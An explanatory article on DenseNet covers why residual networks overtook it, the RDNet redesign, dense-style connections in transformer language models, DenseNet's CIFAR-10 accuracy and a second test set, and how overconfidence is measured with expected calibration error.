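Shared memory made very deep DenseNets practical within a year of the original paper, yet most later image networks used residual connections. Kim and colleagues attribute this to several weaknesses of DenseNet, one of which is width. Recomputation avoids storing the intermediate copies, but the stack of feature maps still grows with every layer, so designers had to keep the growth rate low.

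Residual connections also make a network easier to modify. A residual block returns as many maps as it takes in, so a designer can replace, add or remove a block without changing the others. In a DenseNet, changing the number of maps one layer produces changes the input of every later layer in the block. Later designs such as ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and the vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, use residual connections.

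DenseNets are also slower than their operation counts suggest. A graphics processor handles one wide layer more efficiently than many narrow ones in sequence, and DenseNet-201 has 98 narrow layers in its blocks. In tests by Kim and colleagues, DenseNet-201 took 38.4 milliseconds to classify a single image, while their redesign took 14.0 milliseconds despite doing slightly more arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also argue that DenseNet had not benefited from years of improvements in training methods. They retrained DenseNet-201 for 300 epochs with newer methods, including stronger data augmentation and stochastic depth, and it reached 79.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, up from 77.4 per cent for the original version. Their account of why ResNets won is a judgement by researchers who wanted to revive DenseNet, but the measurements of speed and training support two parts of it.

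### The 2024 revival

The redesign is called RDNet, short for revitalised DenseNet. Kim and colleagues start from a conjecture about rank, which measures how much independent information a layer's outputs carry. In a table with one row per image and one column per feature, the rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Adding a layer's output to a table with 160 columns leaves 160 columns, so the rank can't exceed 160. Joining 12 new columns raises the limit to 172. The new columns are unlikely to be weighted sums of the old ones because they come from a non-linear operation.

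Kim and colleagues conjecture that raising the rank often, in small steps, helps a network represent more. They also expect transition layers to remove columns without losing much rank, as long as they don't remove too many. But a high rank doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a residual network can also get more columns by being wider from the start, so the useful comparison is between networks with similar budgets.

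They made that comparison by training over 15,000 randomly generated networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks varied in depth, width, filter size and type of block, within limits on parameters, computation and memory. Some combined feature maps by addition and the others by concatenation. Average accuracy was 56.8 per cent with concatenation and 55.9 per cent with addition, and concatenation was more accurate in all five groups of settings.

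With so many networks, a gap of 0.9 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between individual networks (standard deviations of 3.9 and 4.1 points). If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a random network with concatenation would beat a random one with addition only about 56 per cent of the time. Depth, width and the other choices together matter much more than the type of shortcut.

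Kim and colleagues then changed DenseNet-201 one step at a time.

| Change | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 with modern training | 79.7 |
| Fewer, wider layers | 79.5 |
| Modern layer design | 80.4 |
| More maps inside each layer | 80.8 |
| More transition layers, higher growth rates | 82.3 |
| Image split into patches at the start | 82.4 |
| Redesigned transition layers | 82.6 |
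| Rescaled channels | 82.8 |

The first change cut the layers in the blocks from 98 to 21 and raised the growth rate from 32 to 120. Accuracy fell slightly, but each training step took about a third less time. The modern layer design used larger 7 by 7 filters and fewer normalisation and activation steps.

The largest gain, 1.5 points, came from putting a transition layer after every three layers instead of only at the end of a block. These extra transition layers reduce the number of maps without shrinking them, which leaves room for higher growth rates. They also depart from the original idea, since a map can stay in the stack unchanged for up to 48 layers in DenseNet-201, while a transition layer in RDNet mixes it with others after at most three. RDNet's results therefore support concatenation over short distances, but provide little evidence about whether layers benefit from direct access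 to maps from much earlier.

A larger version, RDNet-B, reached 84.4 per cent, compared with 83.8 for a ConvNeXt of about the same size. But RDNet-B took 13 per cent longer to classify a batch of images and used 6.9 gigabytes of memory instead of 5.4. Some newer networks were slightly more accurate than RDNet but much slower. Kim and colleagues stopped at 186 million parameters because they lacked computing resources, so it is unknown how well the design scales beyond that.

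### Dense connections in language models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its changes to them through residual connections. Modern models have dozens of blocks, and their vectors contain thousands of numbers. Joining the outputs of all earlier blocks would make the input to the last blocks dozens of times wider, so researchers have mostly used weighted sums of them instead.

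Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, add one such sum after every block. With X_0 for the initial token vectors and X_j for the output of block j, the input to block i + 1 is

Y_i = α_(i,0) X_0 + α_(i,1) X_1 + … + α_(i,i) X_i

where each α is a single learned number. A model with 48 blocks needs only 1,224 of them. Training starts with a weight of one on the latest block and zero on all the others, which makes the model an ordinary transformer at first.

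A weighted sum keeps the vectors the same length, but the next block can do much less with it than with concatenated inputs. With concatenation, a layer can apply a different weight matrix to each source, computing W_0 X_0 + W_1 X_1 + …, up to the latest block. With a weighted sum, it applies one matrix W to the total, so each source gets the same matrix scaled by a single number. The layer therefore can't pick out one feature from block 3 and a different one from block 7. *Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (2026) draws the same contrast, describing concatenation as lossless because it doesn't compress the earlier outputs.

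Pagliardini and colleagues found that even this restricted form improved perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss per token, so lower is better. A 48-block transformer had a perplexity of 18.61, and the DenseFormer of the same depth had 17.84, about the same as an ordinary transformer with 72 blocks. Computing the sums slowed the model by about a fifth. Using only every fourth block's output, and adding a sum only after every fifth block, removed most of that slowdown and left the perplexity at 17.87.

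Pagliardini and colleagues found that most of the learned α weights were small, yet perplexity rose sharply when they removed more than the smallest 15 per cent. Small weights can matter a good deal, at least in that model, which is another reason to be careful with the DenseNet-40 heat map.

A DenseFormer uses the same weights for every token. *MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to compute separate weights for each token from its current vector. A transformer's attention step compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of their values to copy. MUDDFormer makes four sums for each block, one each for the queries, keys, values and residual connection, which restores some of the choice that a single sum takes away.

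Xiao and colleagues tested the additions one by one on a model with 405 million parameters. Fixed weights lowered perplexity from 11.68 to 11.44, weights computed for each token lowered it to 11.09, and four separate sums lowered it to 10.83. Giving later blocks more parameters lowered it to 10.77. A model with the extra connections and 2.8 billion parameters matched the perplexity of an ordinary model with 6.9 billion and came within 0.1 points of its average accuracy on standard tasks. The connections added 0.4 per cent to the arithmetic but slowed training by 4 to 16 per cent and text generation by 6 to 12 per cent. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that uses a simpler version with one sum per block.

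The Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi language models, proposed another variant in 2026 called Attention Residuals. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the variant addresses a problem with ordinary residual connections, which add every layer's output with equal weight, so the total grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. Attention Residuals sets the weights with a softmax over the earlier layers, so they are positive and sum to one. Another version saves memory by grouping layers and weighting the groups instead.

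*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using the grouped version, with eight layers to a group, in an 80-billion-parameter model. Memory is a problem here too, though a milder one than in DenseNet, because a naive implementation of the full version has to keep three sets of values for each transformer block instead of one. As with DenseNet, the developers save memory by recomputing some of the values during the backward pass.

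An independent comparison was much less favourable. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models, using the same data and settings for every design, and compared their average accuracy on 12 tasks. They tested four changes to residual connections, and none beat the ordinary transformer, which scored 48.3 per cent. DenseFormer scored 48.1, a difference within the noise between runs, and Attention Residuals scored only 42.2.

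The DenseFormer result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, fixed weights reduced the cross-entropy loss by only about 0.02, which may be too little to show up in task accuracy. The result for Attention Residuals is harder to reconcile with the method's use in an 80-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each design, so the method may depend on tuning or on implementation details. They didn't test MUDDFormer, which in its developers' tests reduced the loss about four times as much as fixed weights did.

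## How accurate is DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and what is it used to test?

The DenseNets that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassify between 3.5 and 7 per cent of the test images, depending on the network's size and whether its training data was augmented. Much larger models now classify almost every image correctly, so CIFAR-10 is no longer much use for finding the most accurate classifier. Researchers still train small DenseNets on it to study their errors and how much confidence they assign to those wrong answers.

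### The training recipe

The CIFAR-10 networks in the original paper all share the same training settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Method | stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 |
| Length | 300 epochs |
| Batch size | 64 images |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut to 0.01 after 150 epochs and 0.001 after 225 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 |
| Augmentation | mirroring and shifting, or none |
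| Dropout | 0.2 without augmentation, none with it |

Momentum makes each training step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. The program keeps a running total v for every weight w. With g for the current gradient (including the part from weight decay) and η for the learning rate, each step computes

v ← 0.9v + g
w ← w − η(g + 0.9v)

Ordinary momentum uses v alone in the second line, and Nesterov's version uses g + 0.9v. If the gradient stays constant, v grows to ten times g, so each step moves the weight ten times as far as it would without momentum. Gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel out. Momentum also makes weight decay about ten times as strong.

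Without augmentation, every epoch repeats the same 50,000 images, which makes overfitting more likely. For those runs, Huang and colleagues added dropout after every convolution except the first. During training, dropout sets each number in a layer's output to zero with a fixed probability, here 0.2. It is turned off afterwards.

"Densely Connected Convolutional Networks" reports the test error after all 300 epochs of training, not the lowest error reached during training.

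### Error rates

The table compares the DenseNets with residual networks of the time, using the figures that Huang and colleagues give.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Error without augmentation (%) | Error with augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40, k = 12 | 1.0 | 7.00 | 5.24 |
| DenseNet-100, k = 12 | 7.0 | 5.77 | 4.10 |
| DenseNet-100, k = 24 | 27.2 | 5.83 | 3.74 |
| DenseNet-BC-100, k = 12 | 0.8 | 5.92 | 4.51 |
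| DenseNet-BC-250, k = 24 | 15.3 | 5.19 | 3.62 |
| DenseNet-BC-190, k = 40 | 25.6 | – | 3.46 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 | 13.63 | 6.41 |
| ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 1.7 | 11.66 | 5.23 |
| ResNet-164 | 1.7 | 11.26 | 5.46 |
| ResNet-1001 | 10.2 | 10.56 | 4.62 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 36.5 | – | 4.17 |

Trained with data augmentation, DenseNet-BC-190 made 71 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images than the Wide ResNet, a residual network with more feature maps per layer. Chance alone would usually produce a smaller difference. The smaller DenseNet-40 was no more accurate than a ResNet-110 trained with stochastic depth, although it had fewer parameters.

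The gap is much larger without augmentation, where DenseNet-40 has an error of 7.00 per cent and ResNet-1001 has 10.56. Some of that gap may come from dropout, since all the DenseNets tested without augmentation used it. The error of FractalNet, another design of the time, fell from 10.18 to 7.33 per cent with dropout and a related method that drops whole paths through the network. But dropout is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because ResNet-110 still had an error of 11.66 per cent with stochastic depth, which also counters overfitting.

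Huang and colleagues evaluated each setting on the test images only once. This kept them from picking the best of several test results, but the table therefore doesn't show how much the error varies between runs. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of this variation: a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 from three random starting points had an average accuracy of 94.69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points.

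Huang and colleagues saw one sign of overfitting, when they trained without augmentation. Raising the growth rate of the 100-layer DenseNet from 12 to 24 gave it four times as many parameters, but its error rose from 5.77 to 5.83 per cent. The difference is six test images, well within the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that the extra 20 million parameters didn't help. With augmentation, the same change lowered the error from 4.10 to 3.74 per cent.

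### What a nearly solved benchmark can measure

The best results on CIFAR-10 now come from large models pretrained on far bigger image collections. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision model with 7 billion parameters that learns from unlabelled images. A linear classifier trained on the model's output, with the model's own weights kept fixed, reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Seven of the eight other models in the comparison scored between 99.3 and 99.5 per cent. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), CIFAR-10 is the third easiest of 18 test datasets.

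A model with 99.6 per cent accuracy makes 40 errors and one with 99.5 per cent makes 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so CIFAR-10 can no longer rank the best models. Comparing these models with a DenseNet also reveals little about architecture, because the DenseNet was trained only on 50,000 small images.

Researchers can still use CIFAR-10 to measure how quickly a network reaches a fixed accuracy. A Stanford competition that ran from 2017 to 2020 set the target at 94 per cent, which is also the accuracy Andrej Karpathy reported for humans in 2011. The last winner took 10 seconds on eight graphics processors, equivalent to about 32 seconds on a single newer one. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) cut the single-processor time roughly tenfold. A method counts only if its average accuracy over repeated runs is at least 94 per cent.

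Researchers who study confidence need a network that still makes mistakes. A DenseNet with 95 per cent accuracy makes about 500 on the test set, enough to compare its confidence when it is wrong and when it is right. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet and three other networks. They found that, for a DenseNet with standard training, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92.9 per cent of the time.

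Zhu and colleagues then tried five training methods that other researchers had proposed to improve calibration. All five lowered the DenseNet's figure, though the smallest drop, to 92.3 per cent, was within the variation between runs. The largest drop, to 84.5 per cent, came from label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below one for the correct class. A method can bring average confidence closer to accuracy and still make wrong predictions harder to spot.

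### A second CIFAR-10 test set

By 2018, researchers had been comparing designs on the same 10,000 test images for almost a decade, and they might have been choosing designs that suited those images in particular. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by collecting a new test set in the same way as the old one.

The researchers took new images from Tiny Images, the collection behind CIFAR-10, and matched CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. The mix can be odd. For example, the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates by following the original labelling instructions, and another removed those that were unclear or broke the rules. They drew about 2,000 images from the rest and discarded any that nearly duplicated an image in the original dataset. They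 finished the set before running any classifier on the new images.

All 30 models they tested were less accurate on the new images, by 4 to 15 points.

| Model | Original test set (%) | New test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| DenseNet-BC-100, k = 12 | 95.5 | 87.6 |
| Neural architecture search | 95.4 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 |

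The DenseNet was trained using public code, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.05, both half the original values. It matched the published accuracy on the old test set. On the new test set, its error rose from 4.5 to 12.4 per cent, and its rank among the models fell from 13th to 15th. It did slightly worse than models with similar original accuracy, but the new test set has so few images that its true accuracy could be anywhere from 86.1 to 89.0 per cent. Recht and colleagues saw no clear outlier among the models.

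A drop of about 8 points is too large to be due to chance, and near-duplicate images explain only a little of it. About 800 of the original test images closely resemble a training image, and most classifiers get 99 to 100 per cent of those right. If the DenseNet got all 800 right, its accuracy on the other 9,200 would be 95.1 per cent, 0.4 points below its overall score.

The drop also does not look like the result of years of tuning to the old test images. Models with higher accuracy on the old test set lost less on the new one, and each additional point of original accuracy went with about 1.6 additional points on the new images. Tuning should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found much the same pattern with newer models in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and the best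 of these fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent.

They conclude that the new images are slightly harder. For CIFAR-10, they reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations, and several checks failed to show how the images differ:

- A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.
- Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data of an older network raised its accuracy on the rest from 84.9 to at most 85.4 per cent.
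- Nine graduate students labelled the images that classifiers found hardest in each set. They did no worse on the new ones, although this was a small study.

The evidence is more direct for ImageNet, where the accuracy of DenseNet-161 fell from 77.1 per cent on the original test set to 65.3 per cent on a new one. When Recht and colleagues built a test set from only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost as high as they had on the original.

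The 2018 paper illustrates the idea with a test set made up of easy and hard images. Suppose a DenseNet misclassifies 1 per cent of easy images and 30 per cent of hard ones. Its original error of 4.5 per cent would then mean that about 12 per cent of the old test images are hard, and its new error of 12.4 per cent would mean that about 39 per cent of the new ones are. Other error rates for the two groups give other shares, but the share of hard images must rise by at least the same factor as the error, which nearly tripled. That would be a large difference between two test sets that people and networks can hardly tell apart. Difficulty probably varies in more complicated ways than two groups can capture.

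The usual 95 per cent therefore describes accuracy on one particular collection of images, and confidence measured on that collection has the same limit.

### Why small DenseNets stayed in use

Small DenseNets have remained common test models mainly because they are convenient. DenseNet-40 and DenseNet-BC-100 have about a million parameters or fewer, so a trained copy takes only 3 or 4 megabytes. Public code exists for both, and the original paper gives a complete training recipe and an error rate to check against. The networks aren't especially quick to train, though. DenseNet-40 needs about 265 million multiplications to classify one image, and training passes 15 million images through the network.

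Once enough papers have used a network, later papers have a reason to use it too. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, propose a way to detect images unlike the training data and test it on a network they call DenseNet-101, trained on CIFAR-10. They chose it "to ensure fair comparison with prior work". When they also tested ResNet-18, they had to rerun the main competing methods themselves, because the earlier papers hadn't used that network. (DenseNet-101 is probably DenseNet-BC-100 under another name, since a DenseNet with three equal blocks can't have exactly 101 layers.)

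Recent papers use DenseNets in this way for two main purposes, one of which is detecting unfamiliar images. Besides *Catalyst*, *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) uses a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR images, and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) includes a DenseNet-BC trained on CIFAR-100.

DenseNets are also used to test calibration methods. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses DenseNet-40 to test a method for correcting a network's probabilities after training. Xie and colleagues use DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 to test a change to training itself. All these papers also test other networks, which helps show whether a method works only on DenseNets.

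Training settings for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 vary between papers. Xie and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on batches of 128 images, with five times the original weight decay and 45,000 training images instead of 50,000. They therefore used about 70,000 training steps, less than a third of the original number. DenseNet-121 was designed for ImageNet and, with ten output classes, has about 7 million parameters, nine times as many as DenseNet-BC-100. Its accuracy is nevertheless lower, at 94.69 per cent compared with 95.49. Confidence figures for "DenseNet on CIFAR-10" from different papers may therefore differ because of the training settings or the size of the network, even when both papers used standard training.

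## How overconfident is a DenseNet trained in the standard way?

A DenseNet-40 with standard training gets about 94 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images right, but its average confidence is about 97 per cent. This three-point gap means that its actual error rate is about twice the 3 per cent its confidence implies. Other DenseNets have gaps of roughly two to four and a half points on the same dataset, depending mainly on their training.

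### From a definition to a number

Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

where the vertical bar means "given that". No finite test set can confirm this, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images get exactly the same value.

Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence into bins. With 15 bins of equal width, each bin covers 6.7 percentage points, and the top one holds every prediction with a confidence above 93.3 per cent. A reliability diagram shows each bin's accuracy as the height of a bar. If the network is well calibrated, the tops of the bars lie along the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. The standard diagram doesn't show how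 many predictions each bin holds, so a bar for 9 images can look the same as a bar for 9,000.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = (n_1/n) |acc_1 − conf_1| + … + (n_M/n) |acc_M − conf_M|

Here n is the number of test images and M is the number of bins. Bin m holds n_m images, with accuracy acc_m and average confidence conf_m. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap |acc_m − conf_m| in any bin, however few images that bin holds. Guo and colleagues took both measures from a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht.

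An invented example with 1,000 predictions and three bins shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence (%) | Correct | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 90 | 55 | 36 | 40 | 15 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 900 | 98 | 855 | 95 | 3 |

The ECE is 0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 15 + 0.90 × 3 = 4.15 per cent. The maximum calibration error is 15 per cent, the gap in the middle bin. The top bin has the smallest gap but contributes almost two thirds of the ECE, because it holds 900 of the images.

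ECE ignores the direction of each gap. In the example, confidence is higher than accuracy in all three bins, so the ECE equals the overall average confidence (93.45 per cent) minus the overall accuracy (89.30 per cent). Suppose the network had instead got 63 of the 90 images in the middle bin right, or 70 per cent. The gap there would still be 15 points and the ECE would still be 4.15 per cent. But average confidence would be only 1.45 points above accuracy, since underconfidence in the middle bin would offset about half of the overconfidence elsewhere. In general,

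|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE

and the two sides are equal when no two bins have gaps in opposite directions.

### The first measurement

Guo and colleagues were the first to measure DenseNet's calibration, in 2017. For CIFAR-10, they trained on 45,000 images, kept 5,000 for validation and measured calibration on the 10,000 test images, using 15 equal-width bins. They trained each network by the procedure in its original paper.

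Their DenseNet-40 had a classification error of 5.91 per cent, an ECE of 3.28 per cent and a maximum calibration error of 22.44 per cent. Its classification error is somewhat higher than the 5.24 per cent in the original DenseNet paper, probably in part because it was trained on 5,000 fewer images.

The published figures don't include the average confidence, but the inequality above limits it. Accuracy was 94.09 per cent, so average confidence was at most 94.09 + 3.28 = 97.37 per cent, a limit it reaches if no bin is underconfident. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) describes overconfidence as the typical state of modern networks, so the true average is probably close to the limit. A calibrated network with an average confidence of 97.37 per cent would make about 263 errors in 10,000 images, but this network made 591.

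The cross-entropy loss (NLL) on the test images was 0.2228. A network that gave the correct class 80 per cent probability on every image would have the same loss, since −ln 0.80 = 0.223. Average confidence was near 97 per cent, but the loss is this high because it rises steeply when the network gives the correct class a very low probability. Even if the 591 wrong predictions accounted for the whole loss, their average loss would be 3.77, which corresponds to a probability of 2.3 per cent for the correct class.

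The gap is wider on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 had an accuracy of 73.55 per cent and an ECE of 10.37 per cent, so its average confidence was at most 83.9 per cent. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues tested a DenseNet-161 on 25,000 images. It had an accuracy of 77.43 per cent and an ECE of 6.28 per cent, so its average confidence was at most 83.7 per cent.

### DenseNet and other networks

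The table gives Guo and colleagues' measurements for DenseNet and the other networks they tested on the same datasets. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network designed in the 1990s. The ratio in the fifth column is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Network | Error (%) | ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error | Maximum calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 5.91 | 3.28 | 0.55 | 22.44 |
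| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.74 | 33.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 5.64 | 4.12 | 0.73 | 34.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-32 | 6.96 | 4.52 | 0.65 | 27.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | 15.57 | 3.02 | 0.19 | 8.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.45 | 10.37 | 0.39 | 21.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 0.59 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 with stochastic depth | 24.91 | 12.67 | 0.51 | 26.42 |
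| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 28.00 | 15.00 | 0.54 | 33.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 0.11 | 10.25 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.57 | 6.28 | 0.28 | 14.07 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 0.25 | 12.20 |

The ratio matters because accuracy limits how overconfident a network can be. A network that was always 100 per cent confident would have an ECE equal to its error. DenseNet-40 could therefore be overconfident by at most 5.91 points on CIFAR-10, and LeNet-5 by at most 15.57. If no bin is underconfident, dividing ECE by error gives overconfidence as a share of this maximum. Guo and colleagues make a similar comparison for a ResNet-152 trained on photographs of house numbers, noting that its ECE was only 0.44 per cent but its error was also very low, at 1.98 per cent.

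On CIFAR-10, the ECEs of DenseNet-40 and LeNet-5 differ by only 0.26 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, because a different sample of 10,000 test images would typically shift the measured accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points. These figures therefore don't show that DenseNet's average gap between confidence and accuracy is wider than that of a network from the 1990s.

DenseNet-40's confidence is a much worse guide than LeNet-5's to how many mistakes the network makes. LeNet-5's average confidence implies about 1,255 errors, and it made 1,557. DenseNet-40's average confidence implies about 263, but it made 591. Making more than twice as many errors as expected would be a serious fault in a network that decides medical cases alone when its confidence is high. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 does worse than LeNet-5 by both measures.

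Among the four modern networks on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 has the lowest ECE, ratio, maximum calibration error and NLL (0.2228, compared with 0.2959 for the next best). The same holds on CIFAR-100. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 is 0.84 points lower than that of the ResNet with stochastic depth, a larger gap than chance in the choice of test images would usually produce. But Guo and colleagues report a single result for each network, and the networks differ in depth and size as well as in how they connect their layers, so the table doesn't show whether dense connections cause the lead. On ImageNet, the DenseNet's ECE is 0.80 points higher than the ResNet's.

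Kilian Weinberger is the last author of both the original DenseNet paper and the calibration paper. He also helped develop stochastic depth, and Geoff Pleiss, another author of the calibration paper, led the work on DenseNet's memory use. This overlap is a reason to look for independent evidence that DenseNet is better calibrated than its rivals. It gives no reason to doubt that DenseNet is overconfident, since that finding is unfavorable to the design.

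### Later measurements

Independent measurements confirm the overconfidence but not the favourable ranking. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy loss as a baseline for focal loss. On CIFAR-10, its error was 5.00 per cent and its ECE was 4.52 per cent, so its average confidence could have been as high as 99.5 per cent. A calibrated network with that confidence would make about 48 errors on the 10,000 test images, but this one made 500. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 75.5 per cent, but its average confidence may have been as high as 96.5 per cent.

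DenseNet-121's calibration gaps are mostly overconfidence, since Mukhoti and colleagues calibrated it best on validation images by dividing its logits by more than two, which lowers confidence. They also tested three residual networks, and DenseNet-121 had the highest ECE of the four on both datasets.

Vasilev and D'yakonov downloaded trained networks from public repositories instead of training their own. They measured the networks' calibration on 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images and kept the other 5,000 for validation. A DenseNet-121 from one repository had an ECE of only 1.86 per cent. They also remeasured the DenseNet-121 from another repository, that of Mukhoti and colleagues.

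The newest figures come from three DenseNet-121 runs by Xie and colleagues in 2026. The average ECE was 2.92 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 8.38 per cent on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.26 points.

| Measured by | Network | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DenseNet-40 | 5.91 | 3.28 | 0.55 | 10.37 |
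| Mukhoti and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 5.00 | 4.52 | 0.90 | 20.98 |
| Vasilev and D'yakonov | DenseNet-121 | 6.08 | 1.86 | 0.31 | – |
| Vasilev and D'yakonov | DenseNet-161 | 6.30 | 2.11 | 0.33 | – |
| Vasilev and D'yakonov | DenseNet-169 | 5.92 | 2.04 | 0.34 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | 5.31 | 2.92 | 0.55 | 8.38 |

The three values for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 range from 1.86 to 4.52 per cent. Differences in measurement explain almost none of this range. When Vasilev and D'yakonov measured the network from Mukhoti and colleagues with their own code and half the test images, they got 4.53 per cent instead of 4.52. On CIFAR-100 they got 20.90 per cent instead of 20.98. They used the same method for the network that scored 1.86.

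Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the range either, because the standard deviation across the three runs by Xie and colleagues is only 0.18 points. Accuracy doesn't explain it, since the DenseNet-121 models from Mukhoti and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues differ by less than a point in accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the first has two and a half times the ECE of the second.

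The remaining explanation is how the groups trained their networks, and perhaps small differences in how they adapted DenseNet-121 to CIFAR's small images. Mukhoti and colleagues trained for 350 epochs, or about 123,000 steps, compared with about 70,000 for Xie and colleagues. The groups also lowered the learning rate on different schedules. Long training at a low learning rate tends to increase overconfidence, so these differences could help explain why Mukhoti and colleagues found more of it, but the recipes differ in too many ways to single out one setting.

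A ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet-26 were also much more overconfident under the longer recipe, which strengthens the case that the training recipe matters. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 17.52 per cent in the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, who used the longer recipe, and 9.19 per cent in those by Xie and colleagues. For the Wide ResNet-26, the figures were 15.33 and 5.41 per cent.

DenseNet's rank also varies between comparisons. In Xie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, DenseNet-121 was better calibrated than a ResNet-50 (3.36 per cent) and a ResNet-101 (3.26), but worse than a Wide ResNet-26 (2.52). DenseNet-40's first place in 2017 may reflect its small size or its particular training run.

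### Weaknesses of the calibration error

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for the whole test set, it is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence at one level can cancel out underconfidence at another. Splitting a bin in two can raise the ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. With one prediction in each bin, even perfect calibration gives a high ECE. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier is always 80 per cent confident, each correct prediction has a gap of 20 points and each wrong one a gap of 80, so the ECE is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 per cent.

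Researchers haven't agreed on a number of bins between these extremes. They usually choose 10, 15 or 20, either of equal width or with an equal number of predictions in each, according to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View…* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022). The paper proves that computing ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve, made up of one sloping line segment per bin, to the test data. A curve with too few segments misses real changes in calibration, and one with too many follows random noise. Kängsepp and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which fits the curve on one part of the test data and checks it on another.

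The choice of bins matters little for an uncorrected DenseNet. If confidence is higher than accuracy in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, wherever the bin boundaries lie. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues got an ECE of 2.92 per cent with 20 bins of equal width and 2.87 per cent with 20 bins holding equal numbers of images.

#### Small samples

ECE also tends to be too high when bins hold few images. If a perfectly calibrated network makes 100 predictions with 80 per cent confidence, it will rarely get exactly 80 right. The standard deviation of its accuracy is 4 percentage points, and the average gap between its accuracy and its confidence is about 3.2 points. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

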